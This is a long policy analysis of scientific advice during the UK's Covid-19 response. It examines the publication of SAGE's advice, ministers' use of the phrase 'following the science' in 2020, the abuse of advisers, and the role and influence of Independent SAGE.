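Once SAGE's minutes and papers were online, readers could compare ministers' decisions with the scientific advice, but not with the economic advice, because the Treasury's papers stayed private. Hallett found that economic considerations were a significant factor in the decisions to ease restrictions in England in the summer of 2020. Without the economic advice, science looked like ministers' only reason when they followed SAGE, and they seemed to have ignored the science when they did not. Bauld told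 Thacker that this made it impossible to know whether the government had disregarded scientific expertise or had weighed it against something else.

The government also had less economic analysis to publish than the public might have assumed. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told MPs in November 2020 that the Treasury had made no specific forecast of the effect of the restrictions. Hallett describes a briefing that September in which the Treasury called the economic effect of a possible "circuit breaker" lockdown "catastrophic" and advised the Chancellor to "push back strongly", but did not analyse the economic cost of going without one. SAGE's modellers faced criticism and had to defend their assumptions in public, while secrecy prevented anyone outside government from questioning the Treasury's weaker analysis.

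The advice that Vallance and Whitty gave in person also remained private. The Commons committee asked the government to publish what the two men had told COBR and the Prime Minister. The UK government did not commit to this, because advisers needed to speak frankly and COBR, as a Cabinet committee, normally keeps its discussions confidential.

### The rules now in force

Under the UK Government's 2024 guidance, SAGE's secretariat publishes minutes and papers "as and when appropriate", in line with the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to official information subject to exemptions. According to the guidance, some material is expected to be removed under the exemptions for policy development, national security and personal information. The Government Office for Science may also set up a sub-group of security-cleared people whose conclusions stay secret. The guidance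 does not cover economic advice. It also contains no commitment to publish early in an emergency, but Hallett reports that the Government Office for Science has adopted firmer internal guidance to publish from the outset, as soon as practically possible.

Hallett's Recommendation 4 goes further. In an emergency on the scale of the pandemic, she wants the UK government and the devolved administrations to publish scientific, economic and social technical advice, along with the minutes of expert groups, routinely and at the earliest opportunity. She allows exceptions for good reasons "such as" commercial confidentiality, personal safety, national security and legal privilege. Her examples do not include policy development, the reason the government gave for withholding minutes in May 2020, although her wording could still allow it.

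In its March 2026 response, the Cabinet Office agreed that clear communication with the public was important, and much of the response concerns advice on how to prepare for emergencies. It said that the Government Office for Science would "endeavour" to publish SAGE's material as soon as practicable, but did not commit to publishing economic advice. It also warned that sharing technical advice could be harmful in an emergency with novel features. "The government of the day" would decide whether to share it, taking into account the nature of the emergency, how mature the advice was and public opinion.

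In March 2020 the virus was new, the advice was changing from week to week and the public was frightened, so a government applying these tests could have kept SAGE's minutes secret again. Public opinion is an especially weak reason for withholding advice, because ministers are most tempted to hide advice when publishing it would turn the public against them.

An AI emergency would probably count as novel too, and secrecy might be better justified than it was in the pandemic. A report on how a model helped people attack hospital computers could teach others to do the same. That risk would justify removing the technical details, but not hiding whether the experts thought the model should be withdrawn. The 2026 response would let ministers withhold both.

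## "Following the science": what ministers said and what they did

Hallett reports that ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the UK government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020, and calls the phrase a "central plank" of the government's communications in that period. On 16 March, the day before the count begins, Johnson said that his measures were "based scrupulously" on scientific advice.

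The government had chosen this kind of language by the start of the month. On 2 March Johnson took over leadership of the response from the Health Secretary. According to the Government Office for Science's closing submissions to the Inquiry, a note of that morning's meeting said the government would tell the public it was "taking all steps possible and reasonable, driven by the science". It would emphasise protecting the vulnerable and keep "as liberal an approach for others as we can". The planned message described the whole approach as driven by science. Scientists could estimate how many infections a liberal approach would cause, but how many to accept was a political choice.

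### Two objections to the phrase

Many witnesses told the Inquiry that the phrase "following the science" hid ministers' own judgement. It suggested that scientific advice alone determined what the government did, when ministers also had to consider jobs, schooling and what was practical. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on political and administrative decision-making, said that ministers used the phrase as a "shield" to hide their part in unpalatable decisions. Whitty called the idea that the government was following the science "a misunderstanding, and potentially a misleading one". Vallance thought ministers had probably meant only that they were listening to the evidence, but he said the phrase "elided the advice with the policy".

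Angela McLean, who co-chaired the modelling group, thought the staging of the press conferences made the misunderstanding worse. Scientists stood next to the ministers, and nobody represented the other kinds of evidence. An economist at a third lectern would have reminded viewers that scientists were not the Prime Minister's only advisers.

The other objection was that the phrase implied a single, settled scientific view. SAGE's advice was a consensus drawn from a range of opinions, and it changed as evidence came in. People who had heard that policy followed the science were confused about why it changed. They also could not judge whether a decision was sound, because ministers seldom explained which findings they had followed or why.

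Hallett accepted both objections. She found that the phrase obscured ministers' accountability by implying that scientists had dictated the path they should take.

A few witnesses defended the phrase. Jason Leitch, Scotland's National Clinical Director, said, "It was true to say that we were following the science." Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, said it did not put too much responsibility on scientists, because politicians considered the advice and then decided. Both may have described their own governments accurately, but neither answers the first objection. A minister who follows advice has still chosen to follow it, and the public could not see Swann and his colleagues making that choice.

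Arlene Foster, then Northern Ireland's First Minister, came closer to a real defence when she called the approach "something of a comfort blanket for society". The lockdown depended on millions of people obeying unfamiliar rules, so it was useful to reassure them that the government was acting on evidence. Ministers could have given the same reassurance while saying that the decision was theirs.

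Johnson told the Inquiry that after a conversation with Whitty on 28 February 2020, he could see "there were limits to the mantra", because many of the decisions involved moral and political dilemmas that only elected politicians could resolve. The note about being "driven by the science" dates from three days later, and all 15 of the press conferences came after that. Hallett observes that the government's communications did not reflect Johnson's realisation. Either he remembers it as clearer than it was, or his government kept using a phrase he knew was incomplete.

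She suggests "informed by the science" instead, which is close to the Welsh First Minister's preferred wording, though she admits that this also leaves out everything else ministers have to consider. A minister can be informed by advice and then reject all of it, so changing the verb would achieve little by itself. It would help more if governments explained more fully what influenced their decisions, as she also asks.

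### How to tell sheltering from deference

Vallance described both deference to scientific advice and sheltering behind it when he told the Inquiry that people would listen "slavishly" to the science and wanted to "slightly hide behind this at times".

The difference between a minister who defers to advisers and one who shelters behind them shows only when the advisers recommend something the minister does not want to do. The deferring minister follows the advice anyway, while the sheltering minister cites only advice that supports the decision and does not mention the rest.

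Ministers can depart from advice without doing anything wrong. A prime minister who says, "My scientists think this is risky, and I am doing it because businesses are collapsing," is neither sheltering behind advisers nor deferring to them. Ministers may also have innocent reasons for not mentioning advice, such as the custom of keeping SAGE's minutes confidential. The evidence for sheltering is therefore strongest when the same ministers cite their advisers prominently on one occasion and leave them out on another.

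### March 2020

Advice and policy moved closely together in March. According to the Government Office for Science, SAGE considered a package of measures on 25 February that it thought could bring R down to about 1. (R is the average number of people each infected person infects, and an epidemic grows when it is above 1.) By 8 March, ministers' briefing papers included a table of measures ranging from isolating the sick to closing schools and social distancing for everyone. The main unresolved issue was when to use them.

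In the week before 16 March, the scientists realised that the epidemic was further advanced than they had thought. Their data lagged further behind events than they had understood, hospitals and GPs were finding more cases than expected, and modelling of NHS data showed that intensive care would run out of room without urgent action. Ministers announced the first set of measures on 16 March and the lockdown a week later. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that ministers had received "clear and compelling advice" to impose the lockdown.

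This looks like deference, and the claim to be following the science was broadly true, although the modellers had been guessing what ministers would accept. In *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19*, Michie, Ball, Wilsdon and colleagues (2022) quote Edmunds on the Coronavirus Action Plan of early March, which told most people to go about their business as usual. Politicians had devised the plan, he said, and "our job was to make it work". (Two of the paper's four authors belonged to Independent SAGE, and it is openly critical of the government.)

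Some claims that the public heard as science had also never gone to the relevant scientists. Whitty warned that people would get "fatigued" if restrictions began too early. According to Michie and colleagues, SAGE discussed "behavioural fatigue" as a reason to delay the lockdown, although nobody had put the idea to SAGE's own behavioural group. Nobody has admitted to introducing the term. Six hundred behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking the government to share its evidence.

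People still disagree about who was to blame for what happened in March 2020. When Hallett's report came out in November 2025, Dominic Cummings, Johnson's former chief adviser, said in a statement that the experts had "advised us to do almost nothing" in early 2020. The BBC's live coverage also quotes him as saying that they were "completely wrong" on most of the big questions. Cummings's evidence to MPs had encouraged a similar account, which Michie and colleagues had already described as convenient for politicians because it shifted the blame onto scientists.

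Cummings exaggerates, since SAGE had considered substantial measures by the end of February, but he is right that the advisers made mistakes. Vallance accepted that SAGE had been "trying to be too precise" about the best moment to act, and Whitty thought the measures of 16 March should have come several days earlier. But if the public believes the government simply followed the science, it will also blame the scientists for the ministers' share of the delay.

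### The July reopening

By early summer the advisers were more cautious than ministers. On 26 May, Vallance, Whitty and Whitty's deputies wrote to Simon Case, who was about to lead the COVID-19 Taskforce. They feared that many small relaxations, each harmless by itself, would together let the epidemic grow exponentially again.

On 23 June, Vallance and Whitty told the Cabinet's COVID-19 strategy committee that the planned relaxation was "treading the line between high risk and being foolhardy". The Treasury understood the warning, and wrote in an internal note that day that the package could push R above 1 and that ministers had to be ready to bring restrictions back. Johnson announced the relaxation the same day, and the government lifted most of England's restrictions on 4 July.

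Ministers were open about part of this. One of the changes cut the recommended distance between people from two metres to one. SAGE had advised on 4 June that one metre carried two to ten times the risk of two metres, with considerable uncertainty. On 26 June the government published a review that acknowledged the extra risk and weighed it against the "severe economic costs" of keeping the two-metre rule. Readers could see that ministers were accepting more infections for the sake of businesses and judge whether they agreed.

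The warning about the package as a whole stayed private. The public could learn from the review that standing closer together was riskier, but not that the government's two most senior scientific advisers thought the reopening came close to being foolhardy. Ministers therefore departed from advice in July and only partly explained why. This is weak evidence that they sheltered behind the science, because the government did not claim that the science had required it to cut the distance.

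Ministers did not consult SAGE or Vallance about Eat Out to Help Out, which the Treasury announced on 8 July, so they had no advice on the scheme to depart from. The Government Office for Science says the scientists' answer would have been obvious, because existing advice already made clear that more indoor mixing between households would make infections more likely to rise.

Advisers had been telling ministers that the room left before R rose above 1 was a limited budget, and that each relaxation used up some of it. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 07 December 2023* (2023), Johnson said that nobody had presented the scheme to him as something that would "add to the budget of risk". The Inquiry's lawyer replied that the scientists had not presented it to him. The Treasury, however, knew about the budget, and had pointed out in a note of 23 June that the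 July reopening left less room for bringing children back to school in September.

### The "circuit breaker"

Infections were rising again by the end of July. The *SAGE 56 minutes* (2020), from 10 September, compare the situation to early February and call more measures "highly likely" to be necessary. A week later, according to the *SAGE 57 minutes* (2020), the committee advised that a single measure was very unlikely to bring R below 1 and that the government would need a package. One option was a circuit breaker, a short planned lockdown meant to bring infections back to a low level.

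Johnson heard arguments on both sides on 20 September. McLean told the Inquiry that scientists recommended a circuit breaker at a meeting that day and that she did not remember Johnson "saying anything" in response, according to the press report *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told*. He also met Tegnell and the dissenting scientists that day. One of the dissenters, Carl Heneghan, professor of evidence-based medicine at Oxford, kept talking to Johnson and his advisers until 1 November.

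Michie and colleagues report a claim that the dissenters' advice influenced Johnson's decision to reject the circuit breaker, and they think he chose advice that suited a preference he already had. Hallett treats the meeting more neutrally, as an example of decision-makers looking for an alternative view. People who complained that SAGE's consensus left out minority opinions have little reason to object to Johnson seeking them out. Heneghan had also been invited to Cabinet Office discussions since April, so the government knew of him before it needed an argument against a lockdown. None of this shows how much weight Johnson gave to the dissenters' advice.

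SAGE met the next day. The *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020) warn that infections could be doubling every seven days and that reversing the rise would take a package of measures. The committee listed five for ministers to consider, starting with the circuit breaker and then advice to work from home. "Not acting now", SAGE warned, would lead to a "very large epidemic with catastrophic consequences", as quoted in Civil Service World's *Ministers accused of 'ignoring own advisers' after rejecting SAGE call*.

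SAGE had not told ministers that a circuit breaker was the only option. It also noted that the conditions in which one would work best were hard to estimate, and that the effect would depend on how well people complied. Johnson could therefore have rejected the circuit breaker and still followed the advice by choosing other measures of similar strength. On 22 September he announced much milder ones, including a return to working from home and a 10 p.m. closing time for pubs and restaurants. Meanwhile, the Treasury had been advising the Chancellor to resist a circuit breaker.

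SAGE continued to press for early action, advising on 24 September that extra measures would be more effective the earlier they began (*SAGE 59 minutes*, 2020). Ministers then designed a system that put each area of England into one of three tiers of restrictions, without consulting SAGE in advance. Vallance and Whitty saw the plan shortly before it took effect. On 9 October Vallance wrote to the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, that under the proposal "we are likely to see increasing numbers of cases". He and Whitty thought only much tougher restrictions in the worst-affected areas or a national circuit breaker had a chance of meeting the Prime Minister's own goals. Vallance acknowledged that the decision was difficult and belonged to ministers, but he wanted them to understand what they were choosing.

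Johnson announced the tiers on 12 October, three weeks after SAGE's meeting of 21 September. If infections had kept doubling every seven days, the fastest rate SAGE thought possible, they would have grown eightfold in that time. The government published the minutes of the meeting shortly after the announcement, according to VICE's *uk coronavirus restrictions likely to go further minister admits*.

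Labour called the documents "alarming". Robert Jenrick, the Communities Secretary, replied that the government had taken "robust action" that "balanced" the effect on the economy, according to the BBC's *Covid*, a news report on the minutes. Paul Hunter, a professor of medicine at the University of East Anglia, complained in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to SAGE documents published last night* that SAGE's summary of the evidence was very difficult to interpret.

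The earlier warnings took even longer to appear. The government published the minutes of 10 September on 23 October and those of 17 September on 30 October, each 43 days after the meeting. By 30 October it was about to announce the second lockdown. McLean considered September and October the worst moment of the pandemic. She said she "could not understand why the government did not act upon that advice".

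Deference cannot explain the government's decisions in the autumn, because a prime minister who let his scientists decide would have imposed tougher restrictions in September. Sheltering is a much better explanation. In the spring, ministers told the public at half of their press conferences that they were following the science. In the autumn, the public learned of SAGE's main recommendation from its minutes, and a minister responded by talking about balance. Michie and colleagues say that, more generally, when the evidence did not suit the government, "following the science" gave way to talk of staying "within the parameters we set".

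The case is incomplete because the Inquiry's count of the phrase covers only the spring. A similar count for September and October would show whether ministers dropped the phrase when the advice no longer suited them. The Inquiry also offers a less calculating explanation. According to a summary of its findings reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), Johnson repeatedly changed his mind during those two months about whether to impose tougher restrictions. He may have said little about SAGE's advice because he had not yet decided what to do with it.

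Jenrick's answer described how governments make decisions more accurately than anything ministers had said about the science in March. Balancing health against the economy was his government's job. But the answer sounded like an excuse in October because the government had spent the spring suggesting that scientists were doing it.

### When the phrase protects a minister

How much protection a minister gets from claiming to follow advice depends on whether the claim is true and whether anyone can check it.

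| | The advice is secret | The advice is public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The minister follows the advice | The claim is true, but outsiders have to take it on trust. Example: the March 2020 lockdown, until the minutes came out on 29 May. | The claim is true and the minister can prove it. Example: the roadmap out of lockdown in February 2021. |
| The minister does not follow the advice | The claim would be false, but it would survive until someone published or leaked the advice. Example: the rejected circuit breaker, until 12 October 2020. | The claim would fail immediately, so the minister has to give other reasons. Example: the tier system, after 12 October 2020. |

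Secrecy helps ministers most when they have not followed scientific advice. In autumn 2020, it meant that for three weeks Johnson did not have to explain why he had rejected the first item on SAGE's list. The scientists could do little to correct a false impression in the meantime. SAGE's participants were free to talk about their own research, but the Government Office for Science says they were asked not to reveal what the committee had discussed.

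Keeping advice secret hurts ministers when they have followed it, as it did over the March lockdown. A government that always followed its advisers would therefore want to publish their advice quickly.

A government that follows some scientific advice and rejects the rest would benefit most from deciding case by case when to publish it, and the publication record looks as though this government did so. It took four days to publish the minutes of a meeting held shortly before the roadmap, and 43 days to publish two of the September warnings. But the official exception for policy that is still being decided, which is meant to give ministers time to think, could have produced this pattern without anyone intending it. When ministers accept advice, they soon announce a decision and no longer have a reason to withhold the minutes. If they reject advice and the scientists keep repeating it, the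 policy can remain "under consideration" for weeks, so the exception delays publication longest when the public has most reason to want it.

Some decisions do not fit the table. In September the government followed part of SAGE's advice by asking people to work from home, so a minister could have cited SAGE for that measure without mentioning that SAGE had also advised a circuit breaker. SAGE gave no specific advice on Eat Out to Help Out, so even publishing all its papers as soon as they were written would not have exposed a disagreement.

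The table also shows only when a minister's claim to be following advice can withstand scrutiny, not whether the public then blames the advisers instead of the minister.

### Abuse of the advisers

Some members of the public threatened or attacked the scientists. In June 2021 two men harassed and assaulted Whitty in St James's Park in London. He needed close protection from the police for nine months. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of his deputies, told the Inquiry that people had threatened to cut his family's throats. The police asked the family in the middle of the night to move out for a few days while officers considered making arrests.

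Less prominent scientists were targeted too. Julia Gog, a Cambridge mathematician who sat on SAGE and its modelling group, received abuse from people who, she said, regarded scientists as "fair game". Photographers waited outside some advisers' houses, and details that could identify a home address became public. The Government Office for Science cites a late 2021 press survey of people who had served on SAGE and related committees. Three quarters of respondents reported significant abuse, but scientists who had been abused may have been more likely to reply, so the true proportion could be lower.

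The Inquiry is inconsistent about how far the slogan was responsible for the abuse of experts. In the report, Hallett writes that ministers' use of it "might have contributed" to the abuse. She went further in her statement on the day the report came out, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*. There she said that the slogan had given the false impression that the government was acting solely on SAGE's advice, and that "as a result" some experts suffered abuse and threats.

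The evidence better supports the cautious version. People who believed scientists had closed their businesses would plausibly direct their anger at scientists, but the Inquiry does not show that the attackers believed this because of what ministers said. The advisers were also constantly on television, which would have made them targets whatever the Prime Minister said. Devi Sridhar, a professor of public health at the University of Edinburgh, received death threats while advising the Scottish Government, whose ministers used the phrase "following the science" less often.

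The abuse may make it harder to find advisers for the next emergency. Van-Tam fears that people will not want these jobs, and Sridhar told the Inquiry that she did not know whether she would serve on such a group again. Hallett recommends giving everyone who joins an advisory group access to support services and advice on personal and online security. She also wants governments to make it much clearer to the public that advisers do not make the decisions.

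## Independent SAGE, the rival committee

Independent SAGE held its first meeting on 4 May 2020 and streamed it live on YouTube. Its founder, David King, had gathered about a dozen scientists to do in public what SAGE was doing in private. King had been Government Chief Scientific Adviser from 2000 to 2007, so he was criticising a system he had once run.

King thought the secrecy endangered scientists as well as the public. According to The Independent's *Coronavirus*, he told Sky News he was "a little worried" that ministers were "setting the scientists up to be the fall guys". In an interview with the journal Science, he questioned whether ministers had been "shielding themselves" by saying that they simply followed scientific advice. Both remarks were suspicions, and King admitted that he did not know what SAGE had advised.

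King traced his views to BSE, a fatal brain disease that spread from British cattle to people. The official inquiry into BSE reported just after he took office. As he understood it, the inquiry found that ministers had told scientists what to say, and he concluded that government science advisers must be free to publish their advice. Jeremy Farrar, a SAGE member who ran the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, also said the advice should be public from the start.

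King had help from The Citizens, a campaign group founded in late 2019 by Carole Cadwalladr, the journalist best known for exposing Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data. The Citizens organised publicity with King's son, a public relations executive, and hosted a fundraiser that brought in about £40,000 from 1,600 donors. These details come from Clarke's *Covid-19's rebel scientists*, a BMJ feature of October 2021. The BMJ had its own ties to the group, since it had run two events with the group and its editor had chaired one of the sessions.

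The Citizens said it had no editorial input into the scientists' statements. However, Cadwalladr wrote in May 2021 that her organisation had been running experimental projects "in stealth mode", including Independent SAGE. Francois Balloux, a geneticist at University College London, objected that the group had presented itself as a spontaneous movement of concerned academics.

### A public committee with private meetings

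The founding members included specialists in public health, virology, general practice and mathematical modelling. Some had close ties to the official system. Deenan Pillay, a virologist who later chaired the group, was a former member of SAGE, and the psychologist Susan Michie sat on SPI-B, SAGE's behavioural sub-group. In June 2020 Independent SAGE added its own behavioural group. By the time of Clarke's article, six of that group's seven members also belonged to SPI-B.

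Calling the group a "rival" is therefore slightly misleading, and King rejected the word. He wrote on Twitter that its members were working to "supplement existing advice", according to a July 2020 analysis from CRASSH, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. Members of both committees told Clarke that the two had never had a working relationship.

The group published reports on particular problems, and on 26 June 2020 it began holding weekly online briefings, just after the government ended its daily press conferences. At each briefing one of the group's mathematicians, Christina Pagel or Kit Yates, presented the latest data, and members then took questions from the public. On average, about 1,500 people watched live each week and another 10,000 to 20,000 watched later. Far more people heard of the group through the news media, which had cited it over 85,000 times by October 2021.

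King had streamed the first meeting to show people "what a peer-review system looks like", including the arguments that led to a consensus. The weekly briefings showed less of that process. Viewers could question the scientists but, as CRASSH pointed out, could not watch them write their reports. The members worked out their positions at a private meeting each week.

Allyson Pollock, the public health doctor who had criticised the shortage of public health specialists on SAGE, was a founding member. She came to think that Independent SAGE ignored uncertainties in the evidence and the harm its proposals could do. She declined to endorse its reports on face masks and mass testing, and asked to add a note of dissent to each. Other members objected. In September 2020 Pillay wrote in an email that "highlighting major differences in our views will significantly reduce our impact". The group did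 not renew Pollock's membership that month.

Independent SAGE would not discuss Pollock's departure with Clarke, except to say that all members had to follow its published code of conduct. It added that industries such as alcohol and gambling had exploited claims that a problem was too complex to act on. That is a reasonable concern about lobbyists, but Pollock was a colleague who wanted a few paragraphs added at the end of a report.

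SAGE's minutes also left out minority views, but Independent SAGE had less excuse, because it had set out to show the public how scientists disagree.

### Reopening schools

The first big test of the group's advice was the government's plan to bring some pupils in England back to school from 1 June 2020.

SAGE had been studying school reopening for weeks. By the start of May, SPI-M and SPI-B had worked through seven scenarios from the Department for Education, in *Modelling and behavioural science responses to scenarios for relaxing school closures*. The *SAGE 31 minutes* (2020), from 1 May, describe reopening for younger children as less risky than for older ones, though SAGE had low confidence that younger children were less susceptible to infection. But the plan kept changing. In *Comments on sequencing of social distancing measures* (2020), from 20 May, SAGE's Children's Task and Finish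 Group warned that the earlier modelling could not be "directly applied" to the current proposals, because the modellers had assumed that schools would reopen on their own or alongside smaller relaxations.

The next day SAGE advised that opening both primary and secondary schools could recreate large networks for the virus to spread through. It also warned that R could quickly return to 1.7 if the government overestimated its capacity for contact tracing (*SAGE 38 minutes*, 2020).

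Independent SAGE published a draft report on 22 May, invited comments from the public and released the final version, *When Should a School Reopen?* (2020), six days later. It concluded that it was not safe to open schools everywhere on 1 June, and that each area first needed a local test-and-trace system that had been shown to work. Its modelling suggested that waiting two weeks would cut a child's risk of infection from 1.46% to 0.72%, and waiting until September would cut it to 0.15%, according to *Independent SAGE publishes final report*, a summary by the NHS pharmacy service SPS.

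A two-week delay would halve the risk but prevent only about seven infections per 1,000 children. The group also stressed that a child's risk of dying was extremely small. Given these numbers, someone who worried most about lost education could open the schools, while someone who worried about children infecting teachers and grandparents could keep them shut.

The two committees largely agreed on the evidence. Both thought that reopening depended on contact tracing and were unsure how much children spread the virus. SAGE described the risks and left ministers to decide whether to accept them. Independent SAGE decided for itself how much risk was too much and called that level "not safe", which made a value judgement sound like a scientific finding.

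Independent SAGE also overstated its case against the government. FE News' *Government failing to follow advice of own SAGE group in opening schools* (2020), a press article based on the group's report, quotes it as saying that the government had adopted none of the scenarios modelled for SAGE. This was a fair criticism of how ministers used modelling, but choosing an option scientists have not modelled is different from rejecting their advice. SAGE's minutes contain warnings and conditions but no recommendation to keep schools closed.

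### Contact tracing

In its first report, *Overall Strategy Recommendations To The Government*, Independent SAGE urged ministers to build up local public health teams to find cases and trace their contacts. The group also wanted people to quarantine for 14 days instead of seven. It published a fuller report on tracing on 9 June.

Two days later, Matt Hancock, the Health Secretary, said that 85% of contacts had been traced. Independent SAGE called this "deeply misleading" because the figure covered only the contacts of the 5,407 infected people whom tracers had reached. The group estimated that the system had missed 75% of new cases. If that was right, and the missed people had as many contacts on average as the others, tracers had found only about 21% of all contacts (85% of a quarter).

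The group was at its most useful here. Anyone could check the objection and accept it without sharing the group's politics, and official advisers who were appearing beside ministers would have found it awkward to make. SAGE itself had stressed in its 21 May minutes that it was important to know the system's "actual, proven" performance before lifting restrictions.

The two committees differed more in what they were willing to recommend. SAGE considered how well tracing had to work. Independent SAGE also said who should run it, and preferred local teams to the national call centres the government had hired. Keith Neal, an emeritus professor of epidemiology at Nottingham, doubted that local teams would solve the biggest problem. He said a quarter of the people who had arranged a test did not answer the phone and would not answer a local caller either.

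### Eliminating the virus

The widest disagreement was over what the country should try to achieve. In July 2020 Independent SAGE published *A Better Way To Go*, which called on the government to aim for "Zero COVID", the elimination of the virus from the UK. The paper called the prospect of many thousands more deaths over the next nine months "unacceptable". It argued that schools and businesses could reopen fully and social distancing could end once the virus was gone.

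The argument was partly about evidence. Chris Whitty told a House of Lords committee that eliminating COVID-19 would be "very difficult" and that smallpox was the only human disease people had managed to eradicate. Gabriel Scally, a public health doctor in Independent SAGE, replied that Britain had a long history of eliminating diseases, including measles (Devlin, 2020, *Coronavirus*). Measles was the better comparison, because smallpox was eradicated worldwide and Independent SAGE was proposing to eliminate COVID-19 from only one country. But Britain had eliminated measles with a vaccine, and in July 2020 there was no vaccine against COVID-19.

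Other specialists disagreed in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Independent SAGE Report 7* about whether being an island made elimination achievable for Britain. Stephen Griffin, a virologist at Leeds who later chaired Independent SAGE, thought it did. Neal answered that Britain was not an island in any useful sense, because it relied on lorries from Europe for food and could not quarantine every driver.

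The rest of the argument was about aims. Kathleen O'Reilly, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, noted that Independent SAGE proposed tools similar to the government's but wanted to use them until there were no cases left. In its report, Independent SAGE did not answer two questions that Mark Woolhouse, the SPI-M-O member who had criticised SAGE's consensus rule, said had to come first: how long elimination would take, and how much more damage a longer lockdown would do.

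This was a serious omission. Rutter had warned of it in May in *More transparent scientific advice on coronavirus measures should help the government*, written for the Institute for Government. She welcomed the new group but thought it might recommend ways to control infection without weighing the wider harm they could do. She recalled that critics had accused King of this during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, when his strict measures "shut down the countryside" and hurt the rural economy. The Treasury was not publishing any estimate of such harm either, so in the summer of 2020 the public could read advice on the virus from two committees but almost nothing about the harm that following it would do.

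Independent SAGE was not always more radical than SAGE. In autumn 2020 it called for early restrictions to slow the rise in cases, but Clarke found that it backed a circuit breaker only after SAGE had done so. That October, Pagel said it was "very rare" for the two committees' advice to diverge.

### Praise and criticism

Richard Horton, the editor of the Lancet, wrote that Independent SAGE had "set a new standard for science policy making". James Wilsdon, who studies research policy at the University of Sheffield, found its way of communicating refreshing in the "rather stuffy world" of advisory committees. Its supporters thought it gave the public a more realistic picture of science than a minister's slogan could. Members still present it as a model, most recently in *Independent SAGE as an example of effective public dialogue on scientific research* (Greenhalgh, Costello and colleagues,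 2025).

The name caused trouble from the start. On 22 May 2020 Angela Rayner, Labour's deputy leader, tweeted that "SAGE" had concluded that 1 June was too soon to open schools. She meant Independent SAGE, and deleted the tweet after people accused her of spreading misinformation. News presenters made the same mistake, and members of the group had to correct them on air. Ian Boyd, a member of SAGE, told Clarke that the name was a device to create "unnecessary friction". Wilsdon, who otherwise admired the group, thought the name made it sound more authoritative than it was.

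The word "independent" annoyed people too. Gavin Morgan, an educational psychologist on SPI-B, felt that it challenged his independence. King had said that an independent group should consist mainly of people who did not rely on government work for their income. By that test, the civil servants on SAGE were not independent, but its university scientists, who were usually unpaid for their advice, were as independent as anyone in King's group.

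King had been on the other side of a similar argument as chief scientific adviser. In 2007, an independent group that the government had appointed advised against culling badgers to control tuberculosis in cattle. King convened a second panel, which recommended culling in the worst-affected areas. Smallman, in *The idea that government advisers can separate science and politics is bogus*, cites research that attributes the disagreement to the panels' different remits and the way each valued the evidence. King's panel considered only the effect of culling, leaving out practicalities and alternatives such as vaccination. A second committee can be very valuable for exposing choices like these, but it makes such choices too.

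The charge that the group took a political side is harder to assess. The Daily Mail called it left-wing, and King replied that political ideology was irrelevant to its work. Its support in Parliament came mostly from the opposition. Five opposition MPs asked for its advice in May 2020, and left-wing politicians such as Jeremy Corbyn endorsed zero COVID. An opposition will naturally use experts who criticise the government, so this support is poor evidence of the scientists' motives. The group named a goal, strengthened its links with zero-COVID campaigns and tried to present a united front, and these choices are better evidence that it was campaigning.

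Pillay more or less accepted this description. He told Clarke that before the pandemic he had thought scientists should leave policy to politicians, but that "science has had to become political". According to CRASSH, the group's website had the tagline "Following the Science". This was presumably a jibe at ministers, but because the site recommended policies, it also blurred the line between evidence and political choice, as the ministers' slogan did.

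The tension was clearest in July 2021, when England lifted its last restrictions. Members of Independent SAGE helped organise a letter in the Lancet that called the decision "a dangerous and unethical experiment". Lewton (2021), in *When Politicians Hide Behind Scientists, Science Becomes Political*, is sympathetic to the group but observes that the letter treated a delay as "a purely logical conclusion". The letter also cited the Health Secretary's warning that cases could reach 100,000 a day, but they peaked at about 45,000. The group said this was because people had been more cautious than the rules required, which is plausible. Modellers on SPI-M-O faced the same difficulty when the public treated their scenarios as predictions.

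That month The Citizens said on Twitter that a member of the official vaccination committee had claimed that long COVID was not real. It listed the other members and invited people to "tag them in & ask them". One senior scientist told Clarke anonymously that this was an invitation to harassment. The Citizens said critics had wilfully misread the tweet. King had founded Independent SAGE partly to stop ministers exposing scientists to blame, but The Citizens, its main backer, was now directing an angry public towards individual advisers.

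### How much it changed

Independent SAGE's supporters credit it with forcing the government to be more open about SAGE. The government published most of the names of SAGE's members on 4 May, the day Independent SAGE first met. King told Science that the timing showed "some kind of sensitivity within government to what we are saying", but Pillay told Clarke that he would not claim the group had influenced the date.

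Pillay's caution is justified, because the government would very probably have published the names without King. It had promised in April to name everyone who consented, before The Times reported the group's plans on 3 May. Greg Clark's committee had been asking for the names, and the Guardian had already leaked some of them. Vallance had started the process that led to publication. Research Professional News' *‘Independent Sage’ aims to show scientists can provide advice* quotes him telling MPs in May that it was "up to politicians to decide" when to release the advice.

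The group has a better claim to have influenced the later release of SAGE's advice. It kept asking for the advice to be published, and the minutes came out on 29 May. SAGE's papers on schools had already appeared on 22 May, the same day as the group's draft report, after pressure from experts and trade unions, according to *Covid-19*, a BMJ news report on the papers. Independent SAGE was one of several sources of this pressure, and no published evidence separates its effect from that of the others.

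Independent SAGE had little visible effect on government policy. Ministers never publicly considered zero COVID, and Pagel admitted that the people who took up the group's recommendations tended to be "the ones without that much power". Wilsdon suggests that the group had a subtler effect by arguing more loudly for restrictions, which moved the middle of the debate and made official caution look moderate. This may be true, but it is almost impossible to test.

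Schools were an exception because ministers did not control the whole decision. Headteachers, parents and councils could choose not to follow the government's plan for 1 June, as Channel 4's *New reports consider evidence for reopening schools* explained at the time. Independent SAGE's members believe that many schools used their report to justify waiting. An unofficial committee can have far more influence on thousands of worried headteachers than on a prime minister who has his own advisers.

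### What made a rival possible

SAGE's secrecy was the "main reason" for launching Independent SAGE, Michie told the Inquiry, according to Hallett. But secrecy cannot explain why the group lasted, because it held weekly briefings after SAGE had begun to publish its minutes and was still publishing articles in 2025. Openness remained incomplete, however. In July 2021 Scally complained that he still did not know precisely what evidence the government was receiving, according to Research Professional News.

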